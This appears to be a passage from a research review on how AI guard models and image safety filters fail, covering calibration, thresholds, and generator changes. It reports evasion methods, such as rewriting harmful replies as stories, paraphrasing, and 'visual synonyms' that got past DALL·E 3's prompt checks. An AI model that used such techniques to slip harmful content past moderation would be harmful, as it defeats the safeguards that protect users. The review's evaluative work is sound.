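*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) provides a closer match for another kind of harmful text. It compares 17 fake-news classifiers on human-written articles and on language models' paraphrases of them. On a collection about COVID-19, the classifiers identified the human versions most easily. On a second collection, LIAR, the results were mixed, and several classifiers did better on paraphrases by GPT and Llama than on the originals. Whether human or paraphrased text is harder to classify therefore depends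 on both the collection and the classifier.

### Calibration and fixed thresholds

Developers often screen a chatbot's replies with a guard model, a language model that classifies text as safe or harmful. A guard is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort N verdicts into bins B₁, B₂ and so on by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence:

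ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

A hypothetical example shows why this matters when the language model changes. A safety classifier estimates the probability that each reply is harmful, for 300 replies from each of two language models, and people then check the replies.

| Guard's probability of harm | Harmful replies, model A | Harmful replies, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
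| 0.3 | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| 0.8 | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

On model A, the guard is perfectly calibrated (ECE 0). On model B, the gaps are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.15, so its ECE is about 0.22. At a threshold of 0.5, it catches 80 of A's 120 harmful replies (67%) but only 95 of B's 185 (51%). Most of the misses on B are in the middle row, where the guard classifies replies as probably safe but most are harmful.

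Lowering the threshold to 0.25 would catch 165 of B's harmful replies (89%) and wrongly flag 35 of its 115 harmless ones (30%). On A, the same threshold would wrongly flag half of the harmless replies, so the developer needs a different threshold for each model.

### Nine guards on replies from ten models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much real guards vary in this way by running nine of them on ten language models' replies to jailbreak prompts. The table shows F1 and then ECE, both in percent, for four of the guards and five of the models.

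| Guard | Llama 2 | Qwen | Vicuna | Solar | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.4, 10.5 | 66.7, 23.0 | 64.0, 28.0 | 54.2, 49.4 | 72.7, 38.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 60.0, 27.4 | 82.4, 17.1 | 83.3, 20.5 | 84.1, 31.0 | 87.7, 23.1 |
| Aegis-Guard-D | 31.2, 40.8 | 66.7, 27.1 | 63.3, 34.0 | 71.2, 22.2 | 89.3, 30.9 |
| WildGuard | 80.0, 17.0 | 91.3, 9.2 | 89.9, 11.2 | 88.5, 15.5 | 94.5, 21.3 |

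F1 and expected calibration error (ECE) both vary widely, but not always together. Llama Guard had its lowest F1 on Llama 2's replies, where it was also best calibrated. This may be because Llama 2 refused most of the requests. A guard that confidently labels most replies safe would then usually be right, but a few errors on the rare harmful replies would greatly lower its F1. Eight of the nine guards had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, which also suggests that its replies differed in content and not just in style. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfident "safe" verdicts from overconfident "harmful" ones, so a high ECE alone does not mean that a guard misses more harmful replies.

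Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from one model, or closely related ones, generalise less well. Llama Guard, trained on replies from Llama models, averaged 62% F1 over the ten models. WildGuard, trained on a more varied set, averaged 87%. Two guards from the HarmBench project, also trained on varied data, averaged about 89%, but the test replies came from a set the project had used to validate them. The guards also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of varied training data.

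Guards also make errors because they respond to the request as well as the reply. When Liu and colleagues replaced replies with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 rated the blank reply 63% likely to be safe, on average, if the request was safe, and 16% if it was unsafe. A guard like this could wrongly flag a cautious model's refusals because of the requests that prompted them.

Temperature scaling, a common remedy for miscalibration, makes all of a guard's probabilities more or less extreme. It never changes which verdict is more likely, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the same replies as before. A temperature chosen on one dataset also doesn't always improve calibration on others. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature using one small test set and applied it to four collections of replies. Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, but another guard's rose from 11.4% to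 14.5%.

Adjusting the threshold cannot fix some errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses 6,642 human labels to test guards on four models' replies to jailbreaks and direct harmful requests. When half the replies to direct requests were harmful, a HarmBench guard was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 3 27B. Another guard, JailJudge, had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the attack, so it could barely rank harmful replies above harmless ones.

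These scores exaggerate how badly guards do in ordinary use. People labelled only replies that another classifier had flagged, and they found most of them harmless. The test therefore left out obvious refusals and consisted mostly of harmless replies that one classifier had already misclassified. Within this difficult set, the guards did slightly better on larger models' replies than on smaller models', so replies from more capable models were not harder to classify.

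### The same content in a different style

Experiments can separate style from content by rewriting a fixed set of replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. A person who relabelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original replies with the stories.

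| Guard | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

WildGuard, HarmBench and ShieldGemma, the text-only predecessor of the image classifier ShieldGemma 2, missed more harmful replies when the replies read like stories. WildGuard's increase amounts to five extra misses among 50 harmful replies. All three guards also wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies, which suggests that the story style lowered their scores in general. A lower threshold might recover some of the misses, but Eiras and colleagues do not report AUC. Llama Guard 3 became slightly more cautious with the story style. Bullet points hardly affected any of the guards, and the news style clearly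 harmed only HarmBench, whose miss rate doubled to 24%.

Ordinary paraphrasing can also change verdicts. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gave six guards a set of replies and several paraphrases of each. Of the replies that a guard confidently labelled unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it labelled safe. Fewer than 1% of the confidently safe replies changed in the other direction. A reply counted as changed if the verdict differed on just one of its paraphrases, so these percentages are not the share of harmful paraphrases that get through. The "unsafe" labels came from the guards themselves, and a small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning.

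Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply similar scores. This reduced calibration error by up to 40% and made verdicts more consistent. For the larger Llama Guard 3, the share of confidently unsafe replies with a changed verdict fell from 58% to 37% in unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, but the share of confidently safe replies with a changed verdict rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

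Other experiments found little or no effect. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added text before or after 600 replies without changing the replies themselves. The additions barely affected most of the eight classifiers, and those that changed only the tone altered at most 2.1% of verdicts, even for the more vulnerable classifiers. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), some language models judged GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of offensive sentences to be as sensitive as the originals, while Gemma and Ministral tended to call the paraphrases formal or polite.

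A classifier's error rate can stay the same even when its individual verdicts change. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes a test on 50 genuine entertainment articles, rewritten to read more like hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called five articles fake before the rewrite and five after, but only two of the articles were the same. GPT-5.2's errors rose from 11 to 16, which could be chance with so few articles.

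The performance of text safety classifiers drops most consistently when hostility is made less explicit. For *SoftHateBench*, Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) rewrote hateful positions as seemingly neutral arguments, producing 4,745 texts about 28 groups. Specialised classifiers, general language models and guard models all did worse on these arguments than on explicit versions of the same positions. The rewriting changes more than style, because it removes the slurs and threats that many classifiers rely on. A language model that tends to write reasoned arguments rather than insults could therefore be harder to moderate, whether or not it is newer.

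### What applies to images

Style probably affects image filters in similar ways. A story can hide harmful instructions from a text guard, much as an oil-painting style can hide violence from an image filter. GPT-4's swearing also shows that a new style can cause false alarms, so a test of an image filter on a new generator needs harmless pictures as well as harmful ones.

Thresholds are another shared problem, but differences in what the generators produce can look like a threshold problem. This may have happened with Llama 2's replies here and with FLUX's sexual images in the moderation tests.

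Text has no pixels, and copying it preserves its words exactly, so experiments on text cannot test the effects of pixel-level traces or file formats. They show that a harmful-content classifier can become less accurate without such traces, but not whether the traces would make an image filter less accurate.

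## Which causes of detector failure also apply to harmful-content filters?

Of the three causes of detector failure, dataset shortcuts apply most directly to harmful-content filters. The one-sided rule partly applies. Generator traces should matter least, because a filter doesn't have to identify where an image came from.

### Content and source

An image x depends on its content s (what it shows) and its source g (a camera or a particular generator). The probability that a source produces a given image with given content is

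p(x, s | g) = p(s | g) · p(x | s, g).

The first factor describes the mix of content, such as how often a source produces violent scenes. The second describes rendering, or how the source turns a given scene into pixels. A new generator can change either factor. A separate rule, h(s), classifies content as harmful or harmless, and it changes when people revise the policy.

For a detector, the correct label depends only on which generator g, if any, produced the image. The synthetic images it must detect follow the mixture distribution Σ w_g · p(x | g), where w_g is the share from generator g. Every new generator adds a component that was missing from the training data.

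The correct label for a filter, h(s), depends only on the image's content s. If some function r recovers that content from the pixels x whatever the source, so that r(x) = s, then h(r(x)) is correct for every source, and the filter doesn't have to learn anything new for a new generator. A detector can't rely on content in this way, because a photograph and a generated picture can show the same scene.

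A change in image content can affect both synthetic-image detectors and harmful-content filters. The detectors tested in *Detecting Images Generated by Diffusers* (2023) made more errors on generated pictures of inanimate objects than on those of people and animals.

Under some policies, the correct label for an image also depends on whether it was generated. For example, a generated picture of a politician's arrest is a deception, even though a photograph of the same scene may be legitimate news. OpenAI warns that, without safeguards, the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 could allow more convincing deepfakes of real people, places or events. A platform that treats generated images differently needs a synthetic-image detector, so it has all the problems of one. The generator's developer does not, because it already knows that the picture is synthetic.

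### A toy filter

Suppose a violence filter scores images from 0 to 1 on only two features, visible blood (content) and film-like grain (rendering). The harmful training photographs are press pictures taken in poor light, so they are grainy, while the harmless ones are smooth stock photographs.

| Training photograph | Blood | Grain | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
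| Harmful 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Harmful 3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Harmless 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Harmless 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Harmless 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

A "content filter" flags any image with blood above 0.5, and a "mixed filter" flags any image whose average is above 0.5. Both classify all six photographs correctly, so accuracy on photographs is no reason to prefer either. Training might well produce the mixed filter, because that filter has a wider gap between harmful and harmless scores (0.40 instead of 0.20).

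Now suppose that four generators make copies of the same six scenes.

| How the copies differ from the photographs | Content filter: caught, wrongly flagged | Mixed filter: caught, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No difference in blood or grain | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| No grain in any picture | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| No grain in harmful pictures, maximum grain in harmless ones | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Blood half as visible | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

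The content filter still works after any change in grain. The mixed filter misses every harmful picture when the grain disappears, but it still scores the harmful pictures higher (0.30 to 0.45) than the harmless ones (0.05 to 0.20), so a threshold of 0.25 would separate them. When the grain is reversed, the mixed filter scores every harmless picture higher than every harmful one, so changing the threshold can't fix it.

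In the last row, the content filter fails because the generator has changed how it renders the content. The mixed filter succeeds only because the grain still happens to indicate harm. A generator that drew smaller wounds with normal blood could produce the same scores, so we can't tell from the filter's scores alone whether the rendering or the content has changed. For the same reason, it was hard to explain why OpenAI's Moderation API missed so many of FLUX's sexual images.

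A filter can fail by relying on rendering, but a detector for these pictures has to rely on it, because the copies show the same amount of blood as the photographs. If the detector learns from the photographs and the grainless copies, it can flag any picture without grain. It will then miss all six copies from the first generator, which reproduces the grain.

### Generator traces

A generator's trace contains no information about harm, so it can affect a filter only indirectly, for instance by distorting details that the filter uses to recognise content. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*. They passed ImageNet photographs through the autoencoders of three generators, trained object classifiers on the resulting images and tested the classifiers on unaltered photographs. The subjects stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy came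 from the autoencoder. They repeated the experiment with images reduced to their fine detail or to their broad shapes and shading. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training photographs | Whole image | Fine detail only | Broad shapes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73.0 | 51.6 | 64.5 |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder | 70.5 | 37.6 | 63.1 |
| Through SDXL's autoencoder | 69.7 | 37.1 | 62.8 |
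| Through FLUX's autoencoder | 70.6 | 37.7 | 63.4 |

Classifiers given whole images lost only two or three points of accuracy, while those given only fine detail lost about 14. Traces like these would therefore have little effect on a filter unless it relied heavily on texture, for example to recognise skin. However, the classifiers learned from processed images and were tested on photographs, which is the reverse of how a filter is used, and the experiment covers only the autoencoder's part of the trace.

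Traces could also affect a filter that has learned to associate them with harm. Many filters work from image features that contain information about an image's source. Four of the five conventional classifiers in *UnsafeBench* are built on CLIP, whose features Ojha and colleagues used to make a detector. Qu and colleagues also found that the numerical representations of their web and generated images formed separate groups, although differences in subject and style could also explain this. Whether a filter uses information about the source depends on whether the source predicted harm in the filter's training data.

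### The one-sided rule

CNNSpot, the detector trained on ProGAN, classified anything without a GAN pattern as "real". A filter's "safe" category is similar by design, because it contains every image without prohibited content. Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, passes any image that isn't close to one of its 20 sexual concepts. Harmful images in an unfamiliar form therefore tend to pass.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the output filter for "racy" (nude or sexual) images caught only one of 64 difficult images (1.6%). Many of them had a small offensive area in an otherwise harmless picture. The filter had learned from generated images, so the unfamiliar layout explains the failure better than an unfamiliar source does. Better training settings and cleaner labels raised the share caught to 48.4%. Adding training pictures with small offensive areas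 then raised it to 64.1%, and checking three overlapping parts of each image raised it to 78.1%.

The parallel with detectors is only partial. The images that CNNSpot missed had no GAN pattern to detect, but a generated stabbing normally still shows blood. The label a filter gives by default, when it detects nothing harmful, matters only when the rendering or layout makes the harmful content hard to recognise.

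A filter can also wrongly flag harmless images if they contain something it associates with harm, just as Perspective wrongly flagged GPT-4's friendly swearing. The one-sided rule predicts that detectors will mostly miss images from new generators, but it doesn't support as firm a prediction for filters.

### Dataset shortcuts

The toy mixed filter uses a dataset shortcut, since grain predicted harm only because of where the photographs came from. Real filters can learn similar shortcuts. The nudity classifiers that Riccio and colleagues retrained on WikiArt paintings and pornography could have done well just by telling paintings from photographs. This would explain why they wrongly flagged so many of the contemporary artworks, which were often photographs.

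OpenAI made training pictures with small offensive areas by pasting racy images over a fifth of each harmless picture. If every picture with a pasted area had been racy, the filter could have learned the shortcut of recognising the pasting. OpenAI therefore made a second copy of each picture with a harmless image pasted in the same place. Designers of detectors use the same idea when they pair photographs with generated copies.

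A filter can also learn a shortcut from an image's content. OpenAI found that images of women were overrepresented among those its training-data filters removed as sexual. It suggests that the available images of women may be more sexualised, and that the classifier may also have learned a bias. Such a bias would cause more false alarms if a generator produced more pictures of women. OpenAI reports in the same card that DALL·E 3 tends by default to depict people who appear white, female and young. Leu and colleagues found that existing filters are more likely to misclassify images of these groups. A new generator could therefore raise a filter's false-alarm rate just by changing who appears in its pictures, even if it rendered each person exactly as a camera would.

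Filters are less likely than detectors to use file format as a shortcut, as detectors could in GenImage, where format separated real from generated images. For filters, format would have to correlate with harm in the training data, which could happen if most of the harmful images were screenshots.

### Do classifiers trained on photographs recognise generated objects?

The case for filters depends on whether a classifier trained on photographs can still recognise content in generated images. Object classifiers are a useful test of this because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows an object such as a turtle.

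*How good are deep models in understanding the generated images?* (Borji, 2022) tested ten ImageNet classifiers on 1,862 DALL·E 2 and Midjourney images of 17 kinds of object. The best classifier identified about 60% of them correctly on its first guess, compared with 85.4% of ImageNet's validation photographs. Its accuracy was below 40% on kites, turtles, squirrels, sunglasses and helmets. All ten classifiers correctly identified more than 90% of the pretzel images.

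Borji concluded that generated images differ greatly from photographs, but the two sets compared differed in content and style as well as rendering. The generated images came from Twitter posts and Google searches, and people may prefer to share unusual pictures. The classifiers often failed on drawings, unusual objects and pictures with several objects, and people also found some pictures of kites hard to recognise. A separate model that answers yes-or-no questions about images scored 77.3% on generated images and 94.7% on a standard test of photographs. Borji suspected that the lower score was mainly due to scenes missing from the model's training data, such as an astronaut riding a horse.

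Even at 60% accuracy, these classifiers fail much less badly than many detectors do on new generators. They choose among 1,000 labels, so random guessing would almost always be wrong, while detectors often fall close to the 50% accuracy expected by chance. The images evidently still contained most of the information needed to identify their content.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues ran a more controlled test with thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025. They prompted each with the names of 200 kinds of object from ImageNet. A classifier trained on photographs recognised the generated objects well, and increasingly well for newer generators. This is the best evidence that recognition carries over from photographs to images from current generators.

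This result may still overstate how well filters will do. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators, when prompted with only an object's name, produce a narrow range of attractive, typical pictures. A centred dog in good light is easier to recognise than one half hidden behind a sofa, so part of the success comes from easy content. A filter would benefit less when users try to disguise prohibited content. In the toy example, a generator that drew only large, vivid wounds would also make the content filter look better than it was.

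### Training on generated images and testing on photographs

Classifiers transfer much less well from generated images to photographs than from photographs to generated images. In *Fake it till you make it*, Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers from scratch on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images of 100 kinds of object, then tested them on photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs |
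|---|---|
| Photographs | 87.4% |
| Generated, prompted with the object's name | 43.1% |
| Generated, with a definition added and weaker prompt guidance | 64.8% |
| The same, with 50 times as many images | 73.3% |

Much of the initial loss came from the content of the images. The generator produced butterflies for "papillon", which is a dog breed in ImageNet, and often produced illustrations for "pirate ship". Adding a definition to each prompt fixed the most obvious confusions, and weakening the prompt's influence made the images more varied. Together, these changes recovered about half of the 44-point loss without changing the generator or its autoencoder. With 50 times as many images, the classifier recovered about two-thirds of the loss. The generator's unfamiliar traces therefore can't explain most of the original gap.

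Some of the classifiers trained on generated images outperformed the one trained on photographs when tested on sketches; the best scored 42.0%, against 39.1%. This advantage disappeared when Sariyildiz and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that when prompts were just object names, classifiers trained on images from newer generators were less accurate on photographs than those trained on images from older ones. They also trained models to locate objects in images. Average precision was 20.2% after training on photographs, 11.9% after training on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images from 2022 and 3.1% after training on Qwen-Image images from 2025. Prompting with detailed captions made generated images better training data for object classifiers, mostly by improving content and broad shapes, but texture hardly improved.

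Transfer between photographs and generated images differs by direction because a classifier trained on varied photographs can usually handle a narrow set of generated images, but one trained on that narrow set has not learned how much photographs vary. This suggests that a filter trained on photographs will transfer better. It also fits the finding that MultiHeaded, the filter trained only on generated images, did worse on web images of sexual content.

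### A developer knows its own generator

A developer can argue that warnings about unfamiliar generators don't apply to a filter on its own generator's output. The developer can sample that generator without limit, so the filter can learn from images rendered the same way as those it will later check. A cross-generator test would therefore measure a problem that this filter doesn't have.

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) reports that, in internal tests, an early version of the company's DALL·E 3 detector caught about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images that were not AI-generated. It also flagged about 5% to 10% of images from other generators. OpenAI had designed it to recognise only DALL·E 3's images, so its answers on other generators' images were usually correct. But anyone who used it as a general detector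 of AI-generated images would have missed about 90% to 95% of those images.

OpenAI's detector still flagged other generators' images at least ten times as often as non-AI images, so it had probably learned some traces that generators share. Training on one known generator also didn't fully protect it from later editing. OpenAI reported that compression, cropping and saturation changes had little effect, but changing the hue reduced its success rate to 82%, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it can detect images made by its own software… mostly*.

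OpenAI offered this detector to research labs and journalism nonprofits for testing. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) calls the detector an "initial research preview" and introduces a public tool that instead checks for signed metadata and SynthID watermarks. Like the detector, the new tool was limited to content from OpenAI when it launched.

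The output filter for DALL·E 3 shows that a harmful-content classifier can perform poorly even when its developer knows the generator. OpenAI trained a small classifier on top of CLIP, using generated images. The first version had an AUC of only 0.637 on one benchmark, named "alpha" for the early trial with users. OpenAI had labelled each training image by running a text classifier on its prompt, so a safe image could be labelled unsafe because its prompt was unsafe.

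OpenAI then corrected the labels with a ready-made image classifier from Microsoft. The classifier's default classifications were unreliable for this purpose, so OpenAI checked 1,024 images by hand and chose a new threshold. Better training settings raised the filter's AUC by 0.102, and the corrected labels raised it by another 0.072. More data added 0.015 and the pasted pictures added 0.025, which brought the AUC to 0.851. The main difficulty was learning what counted as racy, and having unlimited samples doesn't provide reliable labels.

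A developer also can't learn from unlimited samples what users will request. In the notation above, it can sample its generator's images of a given scene, p(x | s, g), but the mix of scenes depends partly on prompts it has not yet seen. Testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 got around text checks with "visual synonyms", such as "red liquid" for blood. Some innocent prompts also produced suggestive pictures.

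### Where the developer's advantage runs out

Image generators are replaced often. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, DALL·E 3 left the company's developer API on 12 May 2026. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reports that ChatGPT's DALL·E tool was due to close that August. A later OpenAI schedule also lists shutdown dates for two of DALL·E's successors. GPT-Image-1.5, whose listed version dates from December 2025, is due to shut down on 1 December 2026. GPT-Image-2, whose listed version dates from April 2026, is due to follow on 10 February 2027. A filter trained on samples from either successor would have needed testing on a replacement in less than a year.

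A generator update doesn't necessarily weaken the filter, though. The safety system that OpenAI tested with ChatGPT Images 2.5 did not measurably worsen when the generator changed, although OpenAI may have improved its safeguards between versions.

The developer of an open model can sample images from its own release but not from every version that users make from it. Further training can change both what a model depicts and how it depicts it. This can cause a synthetic-image detector to fail, as Cao and colleagues found, but can also make harmful content easier for a classifier to recognize, as the Moderation API's results on SDXL and Juggernaut-XL suggest.

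A social platform receives images from anywhere, so it has the least information about their source. In the toy example, the mixed filter ranks images correctly within each source but needs a lower threshold for grainless pictures than for photographs. A harmful grainless picture and a harmless photograph both score 0.30, so no single threshold can classify both correctly. A developer who knows that every picture comes from the grainless generator can use a threshold of 0.25.

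The platform could run a detector first and set the filter's threshold based on the result. But if the detector mistook a new generator's images for photographs, the platform would apply the wrong threshold and the filter would miss harmful ones. The detector's error could therefore cause the filter to fail even if the generator's traces did not affect the filter directly.

Some classifiers now report content and source separately. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a classifier for child sexual abuse material that OpenAI offers to vetted organisations. It also estimates whether such an image is AI-generated. On user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. SafetyKit, an early partner, found that the classifier detected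 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, so it can recognise this content in more than just photographs. The published figures don't compare its recall on photographs with its recall on photorealistic generated images.

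## How can a developer test and improve a filter for its own generator?

A developer can train its filter on labelled generated images, then test the filter on the same scenes each time the generator changes. Researchers have published several ways to fit a filter to a generator, but have rarely tested the fitted filter on a different generator.

### Training on generated images

Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA with LoRA on 80% of UnsafeBench, about 8,100 images, roughly half of them generated. Each training example combined an image, a written policy listing some of the 11 categories, and the correct answer. Every unsafe image appeared both with a policy that prohibited its content, where the correct answer was "unsafe", and with one that didn't, where it was "safe". LLaVA therefore had to apply the policy rather than memorise one answer per image.

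Qu and colleagues also used CLIP's image features to train two classifiers that need less compute on the same data. Linear probing trains a small network for each category on those features. Prompt learning adjusts the numerical form of a safe and an unsafe description so that images match the right one. The table gives F1 scores on the remaining UnsafeBench images and on five outside datasets.

| Test images | PerspectiveVision | Linear probing | Prompt learning | GPT-4V |
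|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench | 0.844 | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
| SMID (morally positive and negative) | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's training data (generated) | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's training data | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.921 |
| Outside average, as reported | 0.836 | 0.752 | 0.802 | 0.830 |

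Linear probing did best on UnsafeBench and worst on average elsewhere. A developer who tested only on held-out images from its own collection would have chosen the classifier that transferred worst.

PerspectiveVision's narrow lead over GPT-4V on the outside datasets means little. The reported averages don't match the individual scores, whose unweighted means are 0.815 for PerspectiveVision and 0.789 for GPT-4V. Three of the five datasets also seem, from Qu and colleagues' descriptions, to contain only unsafe images, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on them.

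On generated images, PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V 0.577. Qu and colleagues attribute PerspectiveVision's higher score to the generated images in its training data, but they did not test this by training a version without them. Prompt learning used the same data and scored only 0.500, so adding generated images is evidently not enough on its own. Several of the same researchers had also created the outside set, which may favour a classifier trained on their labels.

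Fine-tuning also made LLaVA harder to fool. When Qu and colleagues made small adversarial changes to images that it had classified correctly, the original model still classified about 70% of them correctly, while PerspectiveVision classified 95% correctly.

A developer that uses a general vision-language model should first try a better prompt. GPT-4V's F1 on UnsafeBench was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether an image was safe, and 0.71 when it defined the prohibited content and told the model to ignore its own definition. But GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost $20 to classify 1,000 images, which would be too slow and expensive for many services.

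### Learning from a small pool of the system's own images

A developer can also change what happens after the filter flags an image. Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues (2026), in *DiSCO*, describe a method that adds words to the user's prompt to steer the generator towards a safe image. People first label 25 safe and 25 unsafe images from the system that the method will protect. When NudeNet flags a new image, a language model proposes additions to the prompt, and the generator makes a rough image from each version. CLIP compares these images with the labelled ones, and the search keeps the prompts with the highest scores:

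J = (1 − λ) × S − λ × U

Here S is the image's average similarity to a sample of the safe images, U is its average similarity to a sample of the unsafe ones, and λ is normally 0.5. After 12 rounds and 180 rough images, the system generates a final image from the best prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested DiSCO with prompts designed to produce nudity, on four generators and on four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with added defences. The average share of prompts that produced an image flagged by NudeNet fell from 32.9% to 18.8%. But DiSCO acts only when NudeNet flags the first image, so it doesn't change images that NudeNet misses. The test also used NudeNet to check the final images, so any nudity it missed counted as safe.

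Much of the improvement may come from generating the image again. Zhang and colleagues tested 340 prompts whose first images NudeNet had flagged. NudeNet flagged 73.2% of the new images with random words added and 63.1% with DiSCO's words. Random words therefore achieved almost three-quarters of the reduction that DiSCO's words did.

DiSCO used a separate pool of labelled images for each of the eight systems, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether one generator's pool works for another. With the same pools, DiSCO still reduced the share of images flagged on two new collections of prompts. When they drew three new pools for Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results hardly changed. A developer could therefore build a new pool for each generator with little effort, even if the old one did not work for it.

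These pools are too small to test a filter, though. If a filter caught 20 of 25 unsafe images, its measured recall would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 91%. The pools also leave out images that annotators marked as uncertain, which a filter in use has to judge too.

### Classifying an image before it is finished

Some filters read the generator's internal representation while the image is still forming. If the filter finds prohibited content, the system can stop and save the remaining computation. Only the generator's operator can use such a filter, and it depends much more on the generator's design than a filter that reads finished images.

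*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2025) describes Wukong, a filter for Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion typically takes 50 denoising steps, and Wukong makes its decision at the tenth. Some layers in Stable Diffusion's denoising network link words in the prompt to regions of the image. Wukong reuses the weights of one such layer to look for seven unsafe concepts, such as violence, and trains a small classifier on the results.

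On images from SDXL, Wukong had an AUC of 0.955 on its own test prompts and 0.877 on I2P, a collection of prompts from real users. The results were almost the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the classifier for those two models, so the results show that the design works on all three, but not that a single trained classifier would. The main comparison included only filters that check the prompt, which are at a disadvantage because one prompt can produce both safe and unsafe images.

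Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, apply the same idea to five newer open generators. These generators learn to move from noise to a finished latent along a nearly straight path. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, the generator has a partly formed latent x_t and predicts a velocity v. The filter can therefore estimate the finished latent:

estimate = x_t + (1 − t) × v

Suppose one number in the latent starts at −1 and should end at 3. Halfway through, it is 1 and the correct velocity is 4, so the estimate is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Real predictions are less accurate, but the estimate already shows a recognisable scene while the latent still looks noisy.

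InGuard's filter checks this estimate 44% to 50% of the way through the denoising steps. Its F1, averaged over pornography, gore and a few copyrighted characters, was 0.3 to 1.7 points lower than that of a classifier run on the finished images. A vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, provided the reference labels. These were over 98% accurate in a manual check of about 1,000 images, but the filter may still have learned the model's remaining mistakes.

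*InGuard* does not report testing a filter on a generator it was not fitted to, and leaves unseen generators to future work. Each generator's autoencoder has its own latent format, so the researchers fitted a separate filter to each generator. They reduced the number of safety labels needed by first training the filter on ordinary photographs converted into the generator's latents. For Z-Image-Turbo, a filter pretrained this way reached an F1 of 90.2% with 5,000 labelled examples, while one without pretraining needed 20,000 to reach 90.3%.

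Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, did test their filter on generators that were absent from its training data. FlowGuard converts each generator's unfinished latent into a small, rough picture, then passes the picture to a classifier that all the generators share. A simple linear formula makes the conversion:

picture = W × latent + b

The developer has to fit W and b separately for each new generator, but this takes only 100 pairs of latents and images, without safety labels. Yang and colleagues report that FlowGuard's F1 was more than 30% higher than existing methods' on both familiar and unfamiliar generators. FlowGuard also removes high frequencies from the picture to reduce noise. This probably removes some of the generator's traces too, which may help the classifier transfer to new generators.

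A developer that often replaces its generator may still prefer to check finished images, because the filter can process a new generator's output without any conversion. But the developer has to test whether the filter's recall has changed.

### A matched test

A test can separate the effect of a new generator from that of a change in content by using the same scenes throughout. A developer could start from the method in *InGuard*, which used a vision-language model to write prompts from real images and then gave those prompts to all five generators. *InGuard* used the real images only as a source of prompts and did not measure the filter's recall on them. A developer could measure that recall and compare it with recall on the generated images.

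1. Choose photographs that the policy prohibits and similar ones that it allows, such as a bloody assault and a surgical operation. Set aside scenes that played no part in training the filter.
2. Write a detailed prompt for each photograph and give it to the old and new generators, with prompt checks and refusals switched off.
3. Put all the images in the same file format and size.
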